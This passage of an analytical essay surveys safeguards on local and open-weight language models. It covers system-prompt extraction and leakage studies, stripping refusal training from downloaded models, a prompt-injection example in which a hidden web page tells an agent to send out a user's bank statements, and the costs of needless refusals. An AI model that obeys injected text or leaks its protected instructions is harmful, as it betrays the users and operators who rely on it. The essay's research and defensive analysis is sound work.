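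Removing knowledge from a model gives the strongest reason to think that making attacks harder is worthwhile. An attacker needs only a few examples to remove a refusal, because the model already has the knowledge, but has to find missing knowledge before restoring it. Someone who has gathered enough accurate text to teach a model the subject may no longer need the model. Filtering is most likely to stop people without expertise, who would also gain the most from a model's help. It also survives ordinary retraining by well-meaning companies, which circuit breaking did not.

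The argument against relying on such safeguards is that the cost of undoing them falls over time, while the safeguard in a downloaded copy never improves. If the total cost halves every year, a $10,000 barrier shrinks to $1,250 in three years, and a developer who wants a $10,000 barrier after three years has to start with an $80,000 one. Better training methods and AI systems that can do the engineering would make the cost fall faster. The barrier also can't exceed the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, which is falling too.

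A filtered model may also need retraining only once. Casper counts about 7,000 models already stripped of their safeguards, and people who download one don't need to retrain anything. If one capable group restored a dangerous subject to a filtered model and uploaded the result, everyone else could download it. Publishing a collection of training text on that subject would similarly make it easier to restore the subject to any filtered model.

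The effort needed to undo a safeguard is weak protection when the safeguard only hides knowledge, because a few dozen training steps already take little compute. It is considerably stronger protection for filtering, where most of the effort goes into finding accurate text and cheaper computing doesn't help much with that. A user who only asks questions and has no such text to supply gets little from a filtered model, however long they keep trying.

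## Secrets kept on a user's own device

Suppose the hardware shop turns its assistant into an app that runs a small model on the customer's phone. The app contains the staff discount code, the instruction not to discuss rival shops, and a filter's list of blocked words. Filtering the training data can't protect any of these, because the shop adds them after training and the assistant needs them to work.

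### Reading the context without asking

Nobody can read the model's knowledge of padlocks from its weights, so a customer who wants it has to ask the model. The system prompt is much easier to get because its tokens have to be in the phone's memory while the model runs. Anyone with full control of the phone can copy those tokens and use the model's vocabulary to convert them back into the exact words, however well the developer trained the model to refuse.

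Sometimes the user can find hidden instructions in ordinary files, without looking in memory. In August 2024 a Reddit user found what looked like Apple's instructions for several of its AI features in files on their own Mac, which was running a test version of macOS, as MacRumors reported in *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024). One set, which Willison (2024) reproduced in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, told the model to keep email replies within 50 words and not to hallucinate. Another seemed to belong to a filter for image requests and listed the categories it treated as unsafe. Willison expected people to find that filter easy to trick.

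The shop could encrypt the file that contains its instructions, but the app would have to decrypt it before the model could read it. The shop could instead train the instructions into the model, so that the app contained no text to copy, but the model might still recite them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to repeat a document that apparently came from its training and not from its system prompt. The shop would also have to retrain the model every time it changed the discount code.

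### Asking a model for its instructions

A customer can't read the memory of a hosted assistant, but may still get its instructions by asking, as users did with Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Willison (2023) published an excerpt of those instructions, credited to a user named Kevin Liu, which includes a rule to refuse anyone who asked for the chatbot's rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Getting the same text repeatedly in new conversations is fairly good evidence that a prompt is real, since an invented one would probably change each time.

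Later models resist revealing hidden text better, but not reliably. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI seemed to be adding instructions that its business customers couldn't see. The model gave the correct date when he hadn't supplied it, so he concluded that some hidden text contained it. GPT-5 strongly resisted sharing that text, but another user extracted some of it.

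The LessWrong post *gpts ability to keep a secret is weirdly prompt dependent* describes tests of how well five OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier keep secrets. Each model played a character who had promised to keep a password secret, and another character tried to get it. The testers ran each version of the scene 30 times per model. GPT-4 kept the password secret every time in some versions, but only 33 percent of the time in the worst one. In another version, which differed from the worst only in the characters' names, it kept the password secret 63 percent of the time.

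The testers couldn't explain these differences and described their results as very preliminary. Thirty runs are also too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that fails one time in ten gets through 30 runs without a failure about 4 percent of the time. Removing the randomness by always choosing the most likely token didn't necessarily help. With that setting, GPT-4 revealed the password in the version that had the 63 percent success rate.

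Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested a much larger set of 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to models from many companies. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and strict orders never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, got the code from 296 of the models, or 82 percent. A code of that length is too long to guess, so the models can't have made the codes up.

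The researchers discarded 17 of the other models and listed the remaining 50 as pending, so the study doesn't show that any model can keep a secret indefinitely. It also doesn't show how often the 296 fail, since each was counted after a single leak. Serpa and colleagues note that a model might treat a meaningless code differently from sensitive data. But they also cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2 percent of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to having their instructions extracted.

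### Leaks without disclosure

A model can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight hosted models a number to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then tried to infer the number from the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. At best, they recovered two-digit numbers every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit numbers 82 percent of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. For two other models, they did no better than chance on numbers with four or more digits.

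According to the researchers, a model tends to avoid the value it has to protect, and this avoidance gives the attacker a clue. Stricter instructions can therefore make the secret easier to guess. With a one-line confidentiality instruction, the researchers identified about 5 percent of the digits for Claude Opus 4.6, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. With a long, detailed policy, they identified 64 percent. The attacker must know how long the secret is and be able to study the same model beforehand. The attack also works less well on longer numbers. With eight digits, the best result was 41 percent of individual digits.

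Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found similar leaks when they gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but when the secret was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to check a great lens. A second model, given a secret and two stories, picked the matching story up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

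A majority vote over five such comparisons would be right about 93 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since some words were much easier to detect than others. When the researchers told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret, most of them avoided it so thoroughly that the avoidance was detectable too.

This test detected no leakage from models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which are plausible sizes for the shop's app. The customer may therefore learn little from the app's stories, but can still read the phone's memory.

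### What belongs in a system prompt

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers, advises them to assume that users will see the system prompt. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that the prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. It says developers should keep passwords and lists of permissions elsewhere and use ordinary software outside the model to enforce any rule that matters. OWASP considers the real risk to be storing a password in the prompt or letting the model decide who may do what, rather than disclosure of the wording. Users can work out many of the rules anyway by watching how the assistant behaves.

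One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot has the daily transfer limit in its instructions. A customer who learns the figure gains very little if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, but if only the chatbot enforces it, a customer who persuades the chatbot to ignore the limit can exceed it.

The hardware shop would remove the discount code from the app. Employees could instead log in at the checkout, and the shop's server could decide whether to apply the discount. The instruction about rival shops can stay, because leaking it would at worst embarrass the shop. Removing a secret from the app is the most dependable way to protect it, but this works only for secrets that the model doesn't need.

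### How Apple divides the work

Apple has built a language model into its phones, tablets and computers, and other companies' apps can use it. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the company's technical report, gives the model's size as about 3 billion weights. Apple compressed most of the weights from 16 bits each to 2, so they take up roughly three-quarters of a gigabyte. The compression lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 67.8 to 64.4.

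Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, describes separate guardrails that check the model's input and output. The input check covers the developer's instructions as well as the user's messages. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error and has to tell the user. Apple has also trained the model to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's messages. But the speakers say that safety instructions are "not bulletproof" and recommend adding protections specific to each app, such as a list of forbidden words.

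Apple can respond to new problems without waiting for a new model. According to the technical report, it may add terms to an overrides list, so that a slur, for example, triggers a warning in the writing tools. App developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that teaches the model a new skill. Each adapter works with only one version of the model. Apple lets outsiders change the model's behaviour to some extent this way without making it open-weight.

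By 2026 Apple's range had grown to five models, which it built with Google. Two run on the user's device. The larger has 20 billion weights but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and the rest stay in the device's storage. The other three run on servers in a system called Private Cloud Compute, where the most capable one handles the most demanding requests. Apple also uses guardrail models for particular languages.

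According to Apple, Private Cloud Compute never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. This protects privacy, but Apple loses one advantage of hosting, the ability to search past conversations for signs of an attack. Anthropic can do this with the Fable 5 data it keeps for 30 days. A filter on the server can still block a reply as the model produces it.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* (2026) reports 28 additional disk images on Macs with the AI features switched on, including one with "safety guardrail" in its name. A filter stored on the owner's machine works only as long as the operating system prevents the owner from replacing or bypassing it.

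Keeping a model closed also makes it harder for outsiders to check. Dittmar, Stephan and Völkl (2026) complain that Apple's language model is opaque and that nobody can analyse it independently.

### Hardware that keeps secrets from its owner

An operator could store the model's weights on the phone in encrypted form, which would protect them from someone who copies the file without the key. But *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected and the others encrypted only the files, so attackers could still take the decrypted weights from memory. File encryption requires the operator to trust the phone's operating system, and an owner who takes control of that system can defeat it.

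A trusted execution environment addresses this weakness. It is a protected area of a processor that keeps its software and data separate from everything else on the device, including the operating system. The processor decrypts the weights only inside this area, which could also hold the system prompt and the filter. The owner would then see only the inputs and outputs. The operator has to trust the chip's designer and whoever wrote the software inside the protected area.

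*SecureInfer* (2025) notes that limits on memory and speed often make it infeasible to put an entire large model in protected memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, more than ten times as much as Apple's compressed model. One solution is to run only part of the calculation there and the rest on a faster graphics chip, but the weights outside then need other protection, such as scrambling. *Amulet* (2025) warns that attackers can learn about scrambled weights from statistical patterns in the numbers or from how the software uses the protected memory.

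These protected areas mainly guard against other software. Someone with physical access to the device can measure or disturb the chip while it runs, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors this way. These attacks take skill and equipment, so few customers would attempt one for a staff discount, but some people might do so to obtain a model that cost millions of dollars to develop.

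Remote attestation lets an operator check a device before trusting it with a secret. The manufacturer puts a private key in the device's chip. When the protected software starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with the private key. The operator's server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the approved version.

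Attestation can restore some of the control that a provider has over a hosted model. If the decryption key expires after a week, for example, the phone has to contact the server again, and the operator can withdraw the model by refusing to renew the key. The expiry would also stop the assistant from working for customers who stay offline too long. The protected software has to delete expired keys and use a clock that the owner can't turn back.

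The operator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a valid signature shows which software started but not whether that software has flaws. Physical access is also a serious threat. In 2025 researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using inexpensive equipment connected to the memory. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Chip makers generally say their server products aren't designed to stop this type of attack. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but on a customer's phone, the person with physical access is the one the operator wants to keep out.

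A provider can also keep part of the model on a server, so that the phone does some of the calculation and the server does the rest. This doesn't depend on the phone's hardware in the same way, because opening the phone reveals only the part stored there. The provider can also limit requests or close an account, as with any hosted model. However, the user has to trust the provider with whatever the phone sends, and the assistant needs a connection.

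The server's part isn't completely safe either, because attackers can learn about a model from its answers. *SecureInfer* cites earlier research in which people recovered details of a model's design, and even its weights, without direct access to it. An attacker could also train a replacement for the server's part, which is easier if that part is small.

### Films and game consoles

Film studios and console makers had the same problem long before language models. They sold people devices that contained secrets and tried to keep those secrets from the owners.

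Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and every licensed player contained a key to decrypt them. In 1999 programmers released software that could decrypt the discs on an ordinary computer. The studios couldn't change the encryption on discs they had already sold, and a new system would have made existing players useless. One decrypted copy was also enough to supply everyone else, since people who downloaded it didn't need to break any encryption.

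Much of the protection on game consoles is instead meant to stop owners from running unauthorised software. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then a graduate student, recovered a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox by reading data as it passed between two chips. Even once people knew how to break the protection, owners still had to modify their own consoles. Console makers could also ban modified machines from their online services. They made later consoles harder to break into, and some of those went years without a publicly known break.

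Secret weights are like the film, because one person can extract them and give them to everyone. Suppose ten million people own a device, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of extracting the weights and posting them online. The chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99 percent. A filter on the device is more like the console's protection, because each owner has to get around it separately unless someone publishes an easy method. The operator may also be able to fix the weakness in an update.

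Delaying the discovery of a secret can still be worthwhile. A game earns much of its money soon after release, and a shop can change its discount code every month. Knowledge about weapons stays dangerous for longer, so protecting it for two years is much less useful.

### Local models and open-weight models

"Local" describes where a model runs, and "open-weight" describes who can have its weights. Apple's on-device model is local, but Apple hasn't published its weights. The hospital's model is open-weight, but the staff can use it only through the hospital's server. People who argue against local models often treat these two properties as one, although they have different consequences for control.

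If the weights are secret, the operator can put the model, its filter and a limit on attempts inside the protected area. The user can then get the model's answers only through that area, so Premise 4, that nothing outside the model can stop the attempt, no longer holds. The phone also has to keep the count of attempts when it restarts, or the user could reset the limit by restarting it.

If the weights are public, the user can bypass even a perfectly working protected area by downloading the same model and running it on an ordinary computer. The protected area can still keep secret anything the operator added, such as a system prompt, a private database or an unpublished adapter, but it can't withhold content the published model can already generate.

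| What the operator wants | If the weights are secret | If the weights are published |
|---|---|---|
| To hide its own instructions and data | Possible while the hardware resists attack | Possible while the hardware resists attack |
| To enforce a filter or a limit on attempts | Possible while the hardware resists attack | The user can run the model without either |
| To prevent retraining | Possible while the weights stay out of reach | The user can retrain a downloaded copy |
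| To withdraw the model | Possible if decryption keys expire | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

A model can move from the middle column to the last one, but not back. If someone extracts the weights and enough people download them, the operator is in much the same position as a developer who published them deliberately. Hardware protection can therefore make a local model withhold content only until someone extracts and shares its weights, and it can't do so at all for a model that was open-weight from the start.

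## What refusal training does when the user can undo it

Developers put a lot of effort into training open-weight models to refuse, even though anyone who downloads one can undo that training. There is good evidence that the training sets a default for people who never alter the model, but little evidence that it makes altering the model harder for people who might try. Almost all the evidence suggests that it doesn't stop a determined user.

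### Defaults, costs and bars

Suppose a family downloads a model to help with letters and homework, and a teenager later asks it how many painkillers would be fatal. Nobody in the house has had reason to change the model, so its refusal training still shapes the reply, and such training works well in this situation. When Qi and colleagues simply sent harmful requests to a small Llama model, nearly all its replies began with a refusal.

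Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that ordinary use of open-weight models, like that of closed models, carries foreseeable risks. On that view, developers should reduce those risks whether or not they publish the weights. The four premises don't weaken this argument, because they concern only a user who keeps trying.

The tampering tests showed that refusals don't stop a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, reaches the same conclusion.

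It is harder to judge how much effort it takes to undo refusal training. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, grants that safeguards of this kind aren't foolproof, but in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) he sees a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. The comparison works less well once somebody has published an altered copy of the model, because other people can use that copy without removing the safeguards themselves, while each locked cabinet has to be opened separately.

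Small inconveniences, such as the skill and labour needed to alter a model, do seem to hold some people back. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 newly altered models a month until late 2025, when a tool appeared that automated most of the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

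The same study found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. This growth began before the automated tool existed, when ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to get, and 10a Labs conclude that convenience matters more to application builders than the number of altered models. Refusal training is therefore a real obstacle only until someone publishes a convenient altered copy, after which users just need the time to find one.

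### How many people use altered models

Nobody appears to have counted the people who use altered models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or less than 2 percent, but this gives little indication of what share of people use them.

Downloads come closer to measuring use. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model, which makes about 179 million in all. But the tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14 percent of the total, and the typical altered model must have far fewer downloads than the average.

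Download counts are also an imprecise measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open model use, warns that bots, automated tests and repeated downloads inflate the figures, particularly for small models. The figures can also undercount users, since a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. But the report finds that downloads correlate strongly with the available usage data, so downloads are probably better for comparing models than for counting users.

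10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. They used a language model to classify what they found and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, who searched differently and stopped a year earlier.

General-purpose chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications of altered models that 10a Labs found. The researchers classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, they complied with 74.1 percent of them.

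These figures show that more than a few experts can get an altered model, but not that most users have switched to one. The default refusal training still matters for everyone who hasn't.

### Whom a local model should obey

If refusals mostly set a default, someone has to decide what that default should be and how strongly to protect it. People disagree partly over what information a model can have and partly over who has the right to control the model.

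Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a model can judge misuse at all. *AI safety is not a model property*, their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful links or attachments. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

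The same difficulty arises with disinformation. A model might refuse to write anything false, but a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses for phishing. They say that refusal training still has some use, and that it matters for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

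Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either kind entirely doesn't help. Some requests reveal enough to act on. A request for a complete method of making a nerve agent contains most of the information needed to judge it, unlike a request for a polite email about an invoice, which contains almost none. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

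Part of their essay is now out of date. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least when used to find software flaws automatically. Two years later, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that AI systems had become very good at hacking, perhaps better than any human. The point about missing context still holds, because a more capable model has no access to the attachment either.

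Casper and colleagues accept that safeguards in the weights are weak, but think it is too early to dismiss them. They describe 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release, and say that research on safety tools made for open-weight models is still limited. If so, the failures so far come from a young field. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also consider it far too early to dismiss such safeguards, and want developers to be as committed to making open models safe as to releasing them.

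The case for more research is much stronger for some safeguards than for others. Filtering the training data has withstood retraining for longer than any safeguard developers add afterwards, so more research on filtering could plausibly help. More work on refusals may improve the model's default behavior, but there is little sign that it will prevent a determined user from getting the content.

Safeguards that people will eventually remove can still be worth funding because they allow more time for preparation. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, tells regulators to assume that powerful models with few restrictions are coming and to get ready for them. One could argue that this preparation is a better use of money than safeguards. Özcan and colleagues want stronger safeguards alongside measures such as stricter screening of orders for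 synthetic DNA, and a safeguard that lasts a year gives the people building those measures another year.

The remaining position is that a model on someone's own machine should do what its owner wants. Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, argues that they are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property rather than a service offered under a company's rules. If much of life comes to depend on AI, he thinks this could be the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Artzi adds that running models on people's own devices could slow the loss of autonomy and privacy.

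Ownership doesn't determine what an owner may do to other people, and Alexander himself lists hacking, harassment and terrorism among the possible uses of open models. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He expects the damage to start small, because AI will make an attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to act quickly once people have died. He also estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the open ones, which should give some warning.

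Alexander acknowledges one serious objection to this. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack may become possible before any small one happens. Also, a ban after the first attack could only slow the release of newer models, and the model used in the attack would remain available.

Much of the dispute disappears if refusals are a default that the owner can change. An owner who can easily retrain a model loses little if it initially refuses some requests, and the teenager in the earlier example gains some protection. But owners have reason to object to safeguards such as SpecDef, which block harmless as well as harmful retraining.

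### A local agent reads a hostile web page

In all these disputes, the user wants something the model withholds. Sometimes the user and the developer want the same thing, and refusal training then serves a different purpose.

For example, a woman might use her laptop to run an agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it browse the web and handle her email. She asks it to compare padlock prices. One of the pages it opens contains hidden text in which an attacker tells any AI agent to find the reader's bank statements and send them to an address. This text enters the context along with the prices, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection.

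The attacker here is in a much weaker position than a user who wants padlock instructions. He can write one part of the context, but he can't delete the woman's request, write the model's side of the conversation, change the sampling or alter the weights on her machine. Premise 3 therefore fails on her laptop, where he can't make unlimited attempts either. Premise 4 also fails, because she can stop the agent, make it ask before it sends anything, or deny it access to her bank statements, and she has good reason to keep these protections on.

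A modest improvement in the model's resistance then helps a lot. Suppose a hostile page takes over the agent once in a hundred visits, and the agent opens 200 such pages in a year. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 87 percent. If training reduces the takeover rate to one in ten thousand, that chance falls to about 2 percent. The same hundredfold improvement in an ordinary refusal would only delay a persistent user running the model on a laptop.

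Models already differ considerably in this kind of resistance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four leading American ones. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to hijacking. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that developers can influence how resistant a model is.

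Open weights let an attacker download the same model and test his page on it as often as he likes before publishing it, though the page still has to work with requests and system prompts he hasn't seen. Training protects the individual user well, but the attacker can still succeed by putting the page in front of a great many agents. At one success in ten thousand, a page that a million agents read would succeed about a hundred times.

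Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to cases like this. The model needs to recognise that text on a shopping page has no authority over the woman's email, which the context usually makes clear, but it doesn't need to work out whether she is a criminal.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

Refusal training works the same way whatever the subject. The same method can teach a model not to explain nerve agents or not to discuss a massacre, and the same retraining can undo either refusal. Chinese open-weight models provide the clearest test of this.

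In 2023 the Chinese government required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent, for example, content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time. The other five refused at most 2.8 percent of the time, and the one that refused most was a version of Llama 2 that someone had altered to refuse less.

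The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain all of it. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate predated the rules, but Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals.

Some of these refusals come from filters on the companies' servers, which don't affect a model run locally. But Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 also avoids sensitive questions when it is run locally. They collected about 10,000 questions that R1 avoided and other models answered. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7 percent of the time, and nearly always gave a stock reply favourable to China instead.

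Other companies soon trained this behaviour away. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released *R1 1776*, a version of R1 retrained to answer such questions. Later that year Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft retrained R1 using about 350,000 examples on blocked subjects. Microsoft reported that the new model answered 99.3 percent of a set of blocked questions, 2.2 times the original's rate, and kept its ability to reason.

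Microsoft added 110,000 safety examples to the same training. On a standard test, the rate of harmful replies fell by more than half. The new model also refused to write out the lyrics of a famous song, citing copyright, while the original had tried to. The same retraining removed refusals that Microsoft considered censorship and added others that it considered responsible.

Albergotti points out that people who welcome the removal of political censorship have to accept that the same freedom lets users remove other refusals too. The article reports that when the American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, the censorship did not carry over. The new model said there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, which the DeepSeek model had denied.

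CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship disappeared. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the work on R1 as evidence that censorship does transfer to models trained this way. Both results could be right, since what a new model learns may depend on which outputs its developer trains it on.

Even an unaltered model may answer freely in another language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese open-weight model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was prompted in Chinese and 7 percent in English. An English speaker might hardly notice a default that a Chinese speaker meets often.

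Retraining can't easily supply facts that a model never had. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left some events, such as protests, largely absent from Chinese text online. A model trained mainly on that text would lack knowledge of those events for much the same reason that a model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge of dangerous biology. Removing its refusals wouldn't add that knowledge.

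### Refusals that get in the way

A refusal can also stop people with good reasons for asking, such as a locksmith's apprentice who needs to know how padlocks open or a nurse who needs to know which doses are fatal. Alexander complains that the hosted model Claude Fable would seize up when he asked it a biology question, though he says it has since become slightly more graceful.

Because malicious requests are rare, even a low rate of mistaken refusals can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 100 of a million biology questions come from people who intend harm. A model that refuses 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the harmless ones turns away 90 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, or more than 200 harmless requests for each malicious one. A provider may accept that ratio if a single success could be catastrophic. The tradeoff is worse for a model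 run on a laptop, because some of the people behind those 90 requests will download an altered copy, while harmless users who don't know about altered copies will still go without answers.

Needless refusals may also drive ordinary users to the altered copies. Document-processing tools made up 16 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, the same share as cybersecurity tools. 10a Labs doesn't report why their builders chose altered models, but legal files, medical records and news archives often describe violence and crime, and a refusal partway through would interrupt the work. Someone who switches for this reason also loses the refusals that might have protected them or their family. A developer who wants users to keep the default refusals should therefore train the model to refuse as little as possible.

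### Training values instead

Developers can train values such as avoiding harm into a model instead of training it to refuse listed subjects. Such a model might handle requests that its training examples didn't cover, and might refuse fewer harmless ones. Both would improve the model's behavior before users alter it. It's less clear that values would survive changes to the weights better than refusals would.

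The Chinese models offer some evidence that broad attitudes last longer. After DeepSeek's R1 came out, developers published versions with the refusals removed, believing that this would also remove the influence of the Chinese state. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, says that tests of these versions still found official framing in the answers. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this framing. Their study is qualitative, so it can't show how much of the slant survived, and CTGT's result points the other way.

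A plausible explanation for the difference is that refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal state, while a political slant can affect which facts the model mentions in thousands of ordinary answers. Some of that slant comes from the main phase of training. Waight (2026) argues that governments can influence models they don't regulate, because state-coordinated media end up in the training text. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that even GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

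A trained dislike of causing harm might persist, as a slant can, in a copy whose maker removed the refusals and didn't check for anything else. But a slant lasts partly because users don't notice it. A user who wants padlock instructions and gets a gentle change of subject notices at once, and can retrain the model on examples of the answers they want. The safety that SafeLM's developers built in from the start didn't hold against determined users either.

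The model could withhold content without openly refusing by giving instructions that look right but don't work. Pan and Xu saw something like this when a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A false answer is harder to detect than a refusal, so fewer people would try to remove the behavior with further training. But false instructions for picking a lock, for example, would mislead a locksmith's apprentice as well as a burglar, and neither would know to look elsewhere.

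## Decisions before release and rules for distribution

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model, change it or decide not to release it. After publication, the remaining control belongs to others, mainly the websites that distribute copies, the companies that run them for customers, and governments.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the most dangerous versions of it they could and tested those, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of open-weight models have often reported only how reliably the released version refuses dangerous requests, and the researchers object that a determined attacker will alter that version.

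They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they trained the model to comply with harmful requests. It then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

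OpenAI's rules define a "High" level of capability, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The company had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 was one point of comparison. The other was a group of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version beat the approximate score of human experts. Testing only for refusals would not have revealed this. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below o3 on the other three. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek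 model with a browser.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there was no refusal to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly. Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 tries would raise its success rate on professional contest problems to 75 percent. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

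"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available without advancing the frontier much. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model in August 2025.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but wouldn't share them. OpenAI's o3 had already scored above the experts on three of four biology tests, so a model that scores slightly below o3 may be quite close to the threshold for "High", and outsiders can't tell how close.

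The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, and didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also didn't consider an attacker who builds on someone else's work, such as a version of the model that a biology start-up with a larger budget might have retrained for honest purposes and published.

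Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that putting back the documents they had filtered out might have helped the attacker. Their worst case is the worst that one team achieved in 2025, and people can apply better methods to the same weights for years. But their comparison with other open-weight models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it should, because they didn't retrain those models, which could also have been made more capable.

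### What a release adds

This comparison with other models measures marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. A new model that explains how to open a padlock adds almost no risk if ten downloadable models already explain it equally well.

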